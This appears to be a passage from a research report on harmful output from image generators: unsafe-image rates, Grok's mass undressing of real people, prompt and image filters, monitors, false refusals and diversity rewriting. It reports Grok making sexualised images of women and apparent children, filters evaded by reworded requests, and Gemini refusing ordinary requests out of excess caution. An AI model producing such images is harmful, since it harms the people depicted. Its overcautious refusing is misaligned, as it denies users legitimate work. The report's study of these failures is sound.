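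| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% |
| Harassment | 34% | 11% |
| Overall | 39% | 25% |

The order of the classes by frequency changed too. Sexual content was among the least common problems in the original test and the most common in the later one. Part of the difference may come from the choice of prompts, but the rates are hard to interpret without knowing which classifier was used.

Qu and colleagues tested four models, including Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, with three sets of harmful prompts and one set of ordinary image captions. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the harmful sets as 500 sentences from the anonymous message board 4chan, 404 prompts from Lexica, and 30 prompts made by putting different phrases into one fixed sentence.

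The classifier used by Qu and colleagues labelled 14.56 per cent of about 17,000 images unsafe. Stable Diffusion had the highest rate, at 18.92 per cent, and DALL-E 2 the lowest, at 7.16 per cent. Qu's summary in *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) gives rates of 15.83 to 50.56 per cent for harmful prompts and 0.5 per cent for ordinary captions.

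The overall figure reflects the researchers' mix of prompts, most of which were harmful. Suppose instead that only 1 prompt in 100 is harmful, and that harmful prompts produce an unsafe image half the time and harmless ones 0.5 per cent of the time. About 1 per cent of images would then be unsafe, half of them from harmless prompts. This assumes that the 0.5 per cent is not just classifier error, which is possible at such a low rate.

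Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### Newer measurements

*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) gave harmful prompts to several versions of Stable Diffusion and found that, on average, only 35.5 per cent of the images were safe. The newest model, Stable Diffusion 3, was the safest, at 55 per cent.

The improper images were also biased. Black people made up about 8 per cent of the people in images of nudity and sex but 24.5 per cent of those in images of gang violence, so a user who asks for violent images may also get a racial stereotype.

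*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, from October 2026, used eight human raters instead of a classifier to judge 1,500 images from five open models with their separate safety filters switched off. Five classes of improper prompt produced 250 images each, and ordinary news captions produced the other 250. An image counted as unsafe even if the problem was mild.

The rate was 89.2 per cent for gore, 47.6 per cent for sexual content, 46.0 per cent for hate speech, 43.6 per cent for stereotypes and 34.5 per cent for self-harm. Nearly half of the images from gore prompts showed extreme violence, but only 6 per cent of those from sexual prompts were extremely explicit.

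With ordinary captions, fewer than 1 per cent of the images contained sexual or violent content, but 3.2 per cent (only eight images) contained a harmful stereotype. This fits the evidence that inherited bias appears without an improper prompt.

Most of these rates are higher than the overall rates from 2022 and 2023, but they don't show that models have become less safe, because the new prompts were far more direct requests for harmful content than most I2P prompts. The study also covers only open models without filters, so it is weak evidence about commercial services that refuse some requests.

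### Grok and photographs of real people

On 29 December 2025, the social network X gave a very large number of people an easy way to make improper images. It introduced a feature for altering photographs with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. SpaceDaily reported that users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Musk joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

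The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, of how many sexualised images Grok produced. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. Scaled up, that is about 3 million images, or 190 a minute.

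The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because 101 is a small number, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. The sampling error for the total of 3 million is proportionally much smaller, at about 30,000 images either way. Labelling mistakes could add to the error in both estimates.

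The New York Times conservatively estimated in *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Its reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to classify whether each image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

This figure is more consistent with the CCDH's than it looks, because the CCDH also counted men and children. Its estimate for women alone was almost 2 million, or about 43 per cent of all the images. A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of some 20,000 images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women, which also comes to roughly 43 per cent. The three groups used different definitions, so the close match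 is partly luck, but it makes a large error in any one count less likely.

None of these counts measures consent, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to it. The counts also cover only one feature during a craze, when people could see what others were doing and copy it, so they are a poor guide to what people ask of image generators in general.

### Whether the restrictions worked

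X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The first step reduced the number of people who could make such requests but didn't change what Grok would do for them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* said that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after the second step.

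The CCDH's sample ends before either step, so it cannot show how much they reduced the number of images. Independent measurement has also been difficult. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on the subject by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and argues that the problem on X goes much further than Grok.

### Investigations, lawsuits and a ban

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations within weeks, and several countries banned Grok. California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January, the day of the second restriction, according to Common Sense Media's risk assessment of Grok (2026).

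The British case has moved slowly. In October, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation. In September, it had warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including X and SpaceX (So, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images*). The states allege that the companies disregarded safety when they built and released Grok, and so allowed harmful sexual images, including child abuse material, to spread (OPB, 2026, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*). The allegations concern the product's design as well as its users' conduct.

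After the outcry over Grok, EU legislators agreed in May to ban "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, Brussels Signal reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December and also covers child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

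Besides tools made for this purpose, the ban covers companies that put a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards. The maker of a general chatbot that digitally undresses people on request could therefore break the law even if it never advertised that use.

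NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the EU's ban on AI nudification began. One day is too soon to judge enforcement.

### Who can refuse a request

A company that runs its own model receives every prompt and can refuse to act on it, even though, as some developers point out, it cannot control what users type. X changed what Grok's users could do within days, so it could have imposed the same limits before the launch.

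Once a model or its code is released for download, as Text2Data's code was, a later restriction affects only people who choose to install it. The safeguards that Kitson mentions therefore suit hosted services better, and it is harder to predict how the EU's requirement for reasonable measures will apply to open-weight models.

People began misusing open-weight models soon after their release. In 2023, Qu described Unstable Diffusion, a profit-seeking community that used such models to generate pornography automatically. Qu and colleagues also tested whether Stable Diffusion could turn known hateful memes into attacks on particular people or groups. When they used DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject, 24 per cent of the images combined the meme with the intended target.

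*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* found that models shared on Civitai produced more harmful images than models from Hugging Face.

The 2026 ratings give a more mixed picture. They include two models that users had altered and that their distributors advertised as able to produce sexual images:

| Model | Type | Unsafe images, sexual prompts | Unsafe images, self-harm prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Original | 66% | 60% |
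| AbsoluteReality | Altered Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 54% | 4% |
| Juggernaut-XL | Altered SDXL | 50% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Original | 36% | 58% |
| SDXL | Original | 32% | 22% |

Juggernaut-XL produced more sexual images than SDXL, the model it is based on, but with 50 images per model and class, the difference could be due to chance. The unaltered FLUX.1-dev had the highest rate, although the paper's abstract describes altered models as particularly vulnerable to sexual prompts. Someone who wants sexual images may therefore not need an altered model, at least if the separate filters are off.

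Researchers cannot legally test a model by generating child abuse material, so *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) looks at ways to assess, without producing any images, whether someone has specialised a model for such material.

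## Checking prompts and outputs

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how a hosted service can check both prompts and finished images. A language model compares the prompt with the company's rules, and the system refuses prompts that break them. A monitor, a model that processes text and images, then checks the prompt and any photographs the user has uploaded. If it finds nothing wrong, the generator makes the image, and the monitor checks that too.

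Suppose someone asks for a poster of a named president slipping on a Coca-Cola can. The request involves a real person, a brand and political satire, and providers have different rules about all three. The result can also depend on the check used, since one may block a request that another allows.

### The prompt check

The simplest prompt check is a list of forbidden words. It is fast, needs very little compute, and makes it easy to see why a prompt was blocked. It would stop the poster if the president's name were on the list. But the check matches words regardless of context, so a list that contains "shoot" also blocks "a photo shoot in a garden", while a violent request that uses none of the listed words gets through.

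OpenAI used blocklists for several categories of prompts to DALL·E 3. In a trial with early users, about 3,500 images from more than 100,000 requests contained public figures, and OpenAI then added more of their names to the blocklists. Occasionally the prompt had not named the public figure, which a list of names cannot prevent, so OpenAI also added a classifier that checks the finished images for public figures.

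A text classifier converts a prompt into an embedding, a series of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses labelled examples to estimate how likely the prompt is to be improper. It can recognise a violent scene even if none of the words describing it are on a list of banned words. But it recognises only the kinds of content in its examples, so a developer who adds a rule about company logos has to collect new examples and retrain it.

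A language model can apply a new rule without further training if the developer writes the rule into its instructions. For example, a policy might allow satire of politicians but forbid realistic pictures of them in accidents that never happened. The language model would then have to decide whether a given poster is satire or a realistic picture of this kind. OpenAI used classifiers for the first check in ChatGPT Images 2.0 and switched to language models in version 2.5.

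### Rewriting a request for safety

A system can remove the improper part of a prompt and generate the rest instead of refusing the whole request. In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts in more detail before passing them to the image model. OpenAI used this step to remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects generically, and vary the people shown. For example, a request for a poster of a named politician slipping on a branded soft-drink can would become a request for an unnamed politician and a generic can.

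OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) provides some evidence that rewriting reduces improper images. The product has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which can reason and search the web before it generates an image. OpenAI trained the thinking model to rewrite unsafe requests as safe ones. It gave both modes the same prompts, written to provoke improper images. Before any blocking, 22.0 per cent of the images from the standard mode broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 6.7 per cent from the thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to the rewriting, but the modes differ in other ways that may have contributed.

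When a system rewrites a prompt, users may not get what they asked for. For example, the joke in the poster may depend on who the politician is. OpenAI acknowledged in the DALL·E 3 system card that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce new biases and conflict with what the user prefers. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to nonhuman things.

Users who get a refusal at least know that the system rejected their request, but those who get an image made from a rewritten prompt may think the model misunderstood. The test of thinking mode also doesn't account for this problem, because an image that ignored the prompt completely would count as safe.

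### The image check

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI built a classifier to detect sexual content in finished images, whether or not the prompt had asked for it. The classifier used CLIP to encode each image and a small model to turn the encoding into a score.

The team first labelled its training images by running a text filter on their prompts. Many of the labels were wrong, because an unsafe prompt can produce a safe image. The team then checked 1,024 of the images by hand to choose a cut-off for a Microsoft image classifier, and relabelled the images using that classifier.

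The classifier also missed images in which only a small area was offensive. To correct this, the team replaced a fifth of some harmless images with a sexual picture. It pasted harmless pictures into other copies of those images so that the classifier could not simply learn to recognise pasted patches. The final version examined three sections of each image instead of only the centre.

These and other changes raised recall from 1.6 to 78.1 per cent (from 1 image to 50) on 64 difficult images, many of them with small offensive areas. Recall on images from the early trial rose from 73.5 to 93.9 per cent. On a third set of images, the false-positive rate fell from 22.3 to 10.4 per cent.

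Video needs broader checks, since a clip can look harmless while someone in it makes a spoken threat. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a system that scans frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts.

OpenAI now uses monitors trained to reason about written policies, which can cover content that ordinary image classifiers were not built to recognise. Before releasing Images 2.0, for example, OpenAI asked the model for diagrams that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had the monitor apply it to all inputs and outputs. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind and reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text system, but gives neither figure.

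### Monitoring accounts

Some misuse can be seen only across many requests. One poster of a president falling is probably a joke, but hundreds of realistic pictures of the same fall could be part of a disinformation campaign.

For Sora 2, OpenAI combines automated detection with human review to find patterns of misuse. Users can report videos, and OpenAI notifies people when it acts against their content and lets them respond. It applies stricter thresholds to users it believes are under 18. It does not report how much misuse it finds through these reviews or how often it penalises someone wrongly.

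When an image doesn't provide enough information to judge it, such as whether the person in it consented, limiting what the product can do can help. At launch, Sora 2 did not offer text-to-video generation of public figures, and it allowed other real people only if they had opted in. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that the model can change what people say in a video, but that Google has restricted this ability while it works out how to offer it safely.

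### Comparing filters by category

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested word lists, text classifiers and image classifiers on the same prompts. It defined 14 kinds of risky content from the usage policies of four image generators and three large technology companies. It collected 12,251 prompts from earlier test sets and from GPT-4o, which wrote some of them to match pictures of logos and cartoon characters. It then used language models to reword the prompts to make the risk clearer, removed near-duplicates, and kept 6,432 that produced the intended content in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

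For the comparison of filters, they used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated two images per prompt. They counted a prompt if at least one risky image got through. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which this happened, so lower figures are better:

| Content | No filter | Word list | Text classifier | Sexual-image classifier | General image classifier (Q16) | All four filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
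| Explicit pornography | 98 | 2 | 1 | 17 | 83 | 0 |
| Borderline pornography | 92 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 84 | 0 |
| Weapons and conflict | 85 | 22 | 11 | 82 | 37 | 18 |
| Blood | 68 | 12 | 26 | 67 | 18 | 11 |
| Terrifying content | 85 | 22 | 28 | 84 | 25 | 18 |
| Other disturbing content | 79 | 29 | 39 | 79 | 37 | 26 |
| Drug crime | 74 | 1 | 3 | 73 | 25 | 1 |
| Illegal trade | 53 | 2 | 24 | 49 | 47 | 1 |
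| Theft and robbery | 73 | 5 | 9 | 68 | 26 | 1 |
| Other illegal content | 64 | 28 | 28 | 63 | 46 | 11 |
| Logos | 74 | 2 | 63 | 74 | 72 | 2 |
| Cartoon characters | 83 | 3 | 59 | 82 | 79 | 3 |
| Political figures | 91 | 18 | 31 | 91 | 76 | 18 |
| Political metaphor | 89 | 19 | 17 | 88 | 60 | 15 |
| Average | 79 | 12 | 25 | 66 | 51 | 9 |

(The paper gives an average of 17 per cent for the text classifier, but its 14 results average 25.)

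Of the two image classifiers, the one for sexual images stopped most pornography and almost nothing else, while Q16 stopped much of the violent and disturbing content but let most pornography through. Testing on only one kind of content could therefore make either filter look effective or useless.

The word list had the best average of any single filter, but it had an advantage because the researchers built it from the test prompts. They did this because existing lists missed too many of the risks. For most categories they took the 20 most frequent risky words, and for the rest they listed every politician, logo and cartoon character named in the prompts. New requests would contain names and words that are not on the list. The rewording probably also made the prompts easier for both text filters to recognise. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that risks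 are generally easier to identify in prompts than in images.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. In a separate test, the word list recognised 99.8 per cent of the prompts about political figures, so at most 0.2 per cent should have got through, not 18 per cent. For weapons, the four filters together did worse than the text classifier alone, which should be impossible if the combination blocks everything that any one filter flags. Differences of a few percentage points between filters may mean little, but these problems are unlikely to explain the much larger gaps between the image classifiers.

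The comparison used no harmless prompts. A filter that blocked every request would have scored zero in every row, so the table cannot show which filter is most useful in practice.

The researchers also ran the prompts through newer models without filters. Stable Diffusion 3 produced risky images for 92 per cent of the prompts, compared with 79 per cent for version 1.4. The researchers suggest that more capable models also follow risky instructions better, which would leave the filters with more to catch. Part of the difference comes from their method, though, because they had kept only prompts that worked in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. Another model, PixArt, produced risky images for 21 per cent of the explicit pornography prompts but 93 per cent of the weapons prompts, which the researchers take as a sign that developers concentrate on sexual content.

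### Open models as moderators

The same team tested six open vision-language models as image moderators. Given only a definition of each category, the best model recognised 76 per cent of risky images on average. All six recognised only 2–5 per cent of images of illegal trade, perhaps because an illegal sale can look much like a legal one.

The researchers then told the models which objects or actions to look for in each image. Recognition of illegal trade rose to between 57 and 88 per cent. The smallest Qwen model improved from 71 to 92 per cent overall and outperformed two larger versions, one with more than twice as many parameters and the other with ten times as many. A live service would not have such a description for every new request, but the result suggests that a moderator needs specific rules. These figures cover only risky images, so they do not show how often the models would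 flag harmless ones.

ShieldGemma 2 is an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, designed for this job. According to the *ShieldGemma model card*, Google tested it on external datasets and on an artificially generated internal one. Artificial images let a developer test every category in a policy, but they may be clearer examples than the images users of another generator produce.

### What OpenAI and Google report

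OpenAI's recent system cards report tests of whole products. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used the same adversarial prompts as in its test of rewriting. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI counted an image as unsafe if the judgements reached a consensus. It then measured how many of the unsafe images each check would have stopped:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
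| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The checks caught a smaller share of unsafe images in thinking mode, probably because rewriting had already removed many of the obvious cases and left harder ones. Users would still have seen unsafe images about equally often in both modes, so comparing recall alone would have made thinking mode look less safe than it was.

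Using both checks helped because they made different mistakes. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 unsafe images, and the prompt check caught 60 of them (69 per cent), not far below its 77 per cent recall across all unsafe images. These figures exclude any unsafe images that the grader failed to recognise, so real recall could be lower.

OpenAI tested the two models in Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, in a similar way. Unsafe images would have reached the user for 1.09 per cent of prompts with Sunburst and 1.41 per cent with Flare, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0. No difference in this measure was statistically significant. The figure for Images 2.0 is almost twice the one in its own card, which shows how much such results depend on the test.

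The product relied on blocking more for some categories than for others. With Sunburst, the system blocked 89.1 per cent of sexual prompts, and 10.4 per cent resulted in a safe image. It blocked only 9.2 per cent of political prompts, and 90.4 per cent resulted in a safe image. If the checks failed, users would therefore see far more sexual images than improper political ones. The system showed unsafe images most often for requests about wrongdoing, at a rate of 2.86 per cent.

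OpenAI wrote these prompts to provoke violations, so the results do not estimate how often ordinary users see unsafe images. Neither card reports how often the checks block harmless requests. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's filters still failed on some reworded requests, although OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

The Sora 2 card is more informative because it covers both kinds of error. OpenAI gathered thousands of adversarial prompts from people who had tried to make the system break its rules. It ran them through a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and measured how well its checks separated the unsafe results from the harmless ones:

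| Category | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The checks for self-harm caught more unsafe videos than the checks for any other category, but they also blocked more harmless ones. OpenAI may have set a stricter threshold for self-harm because it considers missing an unsafe video worse than blocking a harmless one.

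Google publishes much less about its filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists the content that its policies forbid and mentions "safety filtering", but gives no recall or false-positive rate. Nor do the cards for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), which are otherwise similar. The Flash-Lite card does include quality scores on 13 image tasks, with margins of error, for Google's models and several competitors. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Imagen 3 in safety tests during development. Customers therefore cannot tell from these cards whether Google's filters are stricter or more accurate than OpenAI's.

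### Why most blocked prompts can be harmless

A filter with good recall and a low false-positive rate can still block mostly harmless prompts, because improper ones are usually rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 prompts are improper, and that a filter has 94 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper prompts | 94 | 6 | 100 |
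| Proper prompts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The filter classifies about 95 per cent of all prompts correctly, but 495 of the 589 prompts it blocks, or 84 per cent, are proper.

Even with perfect recall, 83 per cent of the blocked prompts would still be proper. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.5 per cent would reduce that share to about a third. With OpenAI's rates for Sora 2, and again assuming that 1 per cent of requests are improper, 84 per cent of the items blocked for self-harm would be harmless, compared with 48 per cent of those blocked for extremism and hate.

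Adding a second check can block more proper requests. If two checks each wrongly flag 5 per cent of proper requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block 9.75 per cent. OpenAI's combined recall for Images 2.0 shows the benefit of using two checks but not how many proper requests they wrongly block.

Tests made up mainly of improper prompts hide the effect. If half of the 10,000 prompts were improper, the same filter would block 4,700 improper prompts and only 250 proper ones.

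Small error rates also affect many people on a large service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. At that scale, a filter that wrongly blocked one harmless image in 1,000 would block about 4 million images a week.

### Who is wrongly refused

There is little published evidence on how often generators refuse ordinary requests, and the reported rates vary widely. *AtelierEval* (2026) tests how well people and language models write prompts, using 360 creative tasks and four image generators. The generators refused 5 of 7,200 prompts (0.07 per cent), all of them judged safe. The rate is low, but the tasks were not designed to approach the limits of a safety policy.

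Refusals can be much more common for particular subjects, as they were for Google's Nano Banana 2 in the bias test by Dai and colleagues. Some of the test's prompts explicitly asked for a stereotype, so not every refusal was a mistake.

Filters for sexual content can also treat groups differently. A word list that contains "breast" will block a prompt for a leaflet about breast cancer screening. A text classifier may learn to treat "lesbian" as sexual because pornography sites use it as a category, and then block a prompt for a lesbian couple's wedding portrait.

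OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 made suggestive pictures from some harmless prompts, and that this was a particular problem for images of women. If an image check blocks such pictures, requests for pictures of women will fail more often, even if the check is equally accurate for women and men.

An overall false-positive rate cannot reveal such a difference. If a filter wrongly blocked 2 per cent of harmless pictures of men and 8 per cent of harmless pictures of women, its overall rate would be 5 per cent when tested on equal numbers of each. OpenAI breaks down Sora 2's false positives by policy area but not by who appears in the videos, so we cannot tell from its figures whether the checks treat groups equally.

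Some unwanted refusals result from the content policy rather than classifier errors. OpenAI's rules for DALL·E 3 prohibited nudity even in a medical context, so a perfectly accurate filter would still block some medical illustrations. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a user complained that the system blocked swimwear, lingerie and sleepwear, and was therefore nearly unusable for fashion work. A single complaint does not show how often this happens. The cause could be the policy or errors in the filter, and better classifiers would help only with the errors.

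Some providers let customers choose how strict the filters are, so a children's app and a medical publisher can use the same model with different limits. Google offers developers four settings for Imagen, from the strictest to one that turns off all optional filters, and warns that a looser setting may allow more objectionable content. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* also describes options to prevent the model from generating people or faces and to report safety scores for inputs and outputs.

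### Running a model without the checks

All of these checks are separate from the generator, so someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave them out. No company sees their requests, so account monitoring is also impossible.

The filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* were additions of this kind. A home user who runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 without them would get the results in the table's "No filter" column.

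## Rewriting prompts, steering generation and editing the model

Blocking prompts or images cannot correct a skew in who appears, because each picture may be acceptable on its own. Developers instead have to change what the model generates, by adding words to the prompt, adjusting the noise estimates during sampling, or editing the model. Most of these techniques can also suppress sexual or violent content.

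### Asking a model to be fair

In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model shows a wider range of people when instructed to in the prompt. They built ENTIGEN, a set of 246 prompts about professions, weddings and things people wear. For example, they added "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender" to "a photo of a doctor". They ended other versions with an unrelated moral, such as "if honesty is the best policy", to check whether any extra text would have an effect.

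They generated nine images per prompt with each of three models and scored the gap between two groups:

score = Σ |a − b| / Σ (a + b)

Here a and b are the numbers of images that show each group for one profession, and the sums run over all professions. The score is 0 if every profession has an even split and 1 if each shows only one group. With CLIP labelling the images as women or men, the gender scores for professions were:

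| Text added to the prompt | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| All individuals can do the job "irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "All genders" can do the job | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Honesty is the best policy | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Compassion is the basis of morality | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The results are clearest for Stable Diffusion, where both gender phrases reduced the gap and both unrelated phrases widened it. But in DALL·E-mini, the remark about compassion reduced the gap more than either gender phrase did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from chance or from changing the wording at all.

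The paper's abstract says that the added phrases preserve image quality, but its ratings are mixed. Raters counted how many of the nine images showed a recognisable person and matched the prompt. For Stable Diffusion's images of professions, the average fell from 8.5 to 3 with the gender phrase and to 3.5 with a phrase about skin colour, while for weddings it stayed at 8. Stable Diffusion also tended to generate several people in one image, so the raters could not assign a gender.

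The phrases sometimes overcorrected. With the gender phrase, Stable Diffusion generated more female than male police officers. Bansal and colleagues say they were studying how models respond to such phrases and do not recommend them as a practical remedy.

### OpenAI's hidden words

In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 so that its pictures of people would better reflect the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the change applies when a prompt such as "firefighter" describes a person without specifying race or gender.

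OpenAI did not explain the method, but users soon worked it out. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes a test by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, who entered the prompt "a person holding a sign that says". DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK", which suggests the system had added the word to the end of his prompt. A spokesperson then confirmed that the system adds a race and gender to underspecified prompts, with "weights based on the world's population".

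This method adds the name of a group to the prompt, whereas the ENTIGEN phrases are appeals for fairness. If the system picks the group at random for each image and the generator follows the added word, the mix of groups over many images will match the sampling weights.

OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Without the starting rate, the figure could mean a rise from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96 per cent. It also measures whether users noticed any diversity, which is an easier standard to meet than matching the makeup of the world's population.

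Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that such secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge how much bias a model has inherited. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" that doesn't change the culture behind the training data.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used ChatGPT, which already rewrote users' prompts, to apply its diversity guidelines. It scored several setups on how well the rewritten prompts followed the guidelines. Tuning ChatGPT's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Having a second language model revise the result raised it to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, giving up most of the measured improvement, because the others made the product slower and more complex. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

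### The Gemini failure of February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of multiracial Nazi soldiers and of medieval British kings shown with historically unlikely ancestry. Albergotti (2024) reports in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* that Gemini also got Vikings and the Pope wrong.

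Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported that Gemini appeared to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into prompts before passing them to the image model, even when the user asked for a painting of America's founding fathers. Part of the evidence came from a user who claimed to have gotten Gemini to describe its instructions, so their exact wording is uncertain.

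A system that inserts demographic terms into prompts makes historical errors if it checks only for words that name a race or gender. "A German soldier in 1943" contains no such words, so the system treats it like "a person walking a dog", even though the date and the army make most of the inserted terms wrong. To avoid this, the system has to account for what a prompt implies as well as what it states.

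Ars Technica cites The Verge's point that some of the pictures in effect erased the history of race and gender discrimination. For example, a picture of an 18th-century assembly that shows women and people of several races hides the fact that the assembly excluded them.

Gemini also refused reasonable requests. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* says that the model seemed to reject every attempt to generate white men. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

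The next day, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, an explanation by a senior vice president, Raghavan (2024). Because Gemini has users all over the world, Google had tuned it to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan says someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

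Conservative critics accused Google of bias against white people. Albergotti argues that nobody at Google set out to produce such images, and blames the controls placed on top of the model. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to solve it in the time available.

Google's account explains the errors but not why the company missed them before launch, when a few historical prompts would have revealed them. In a memo that Albergotti published in full, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes and more rigorous testing, which suggests that he also thought the checks before launch were inadequate.

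Later that year, Google replaced Imagen 2 with Imagen 3 and began to let users generate pictures of people again, starting with paying users who wrote in English. Google's *New in Gemini* says the new version does not support photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depiction of minors. It mentions technical improvements and better tests but gives no figures and does not explain what determines when the system varies the people it shows.

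Excessive caution may have outlasted the historical errors, since Google's newer Nano Banana 2 still returned no image for many requests in the bias test by Dai and colleagues.

Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* concluded that recent fixes had backfired, either producing too little diversity or adding it where it was inappropriate. It left open whether changing prompts could ever be enough without also changing the training data.

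### Hidden instructions in newer generators

Many recent image models use a language model to interpret the prompt. The developer gives it a system prompt, which is standing instructions that users don't see. These instructions typically tell it to describe colours, quantities and positions in detail. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) examined whether they also affect who appears in the images.

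They wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, from "A botanist" to long descriptions, and generated ten images per prompt with eight models. Four of the models use a language model in this way, and the other four use older kinds of text encoder. The bias score measures how far the images are from equal shares of each gender, age group, ethnicity and type of appearance. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores any trait the prompt specifies.

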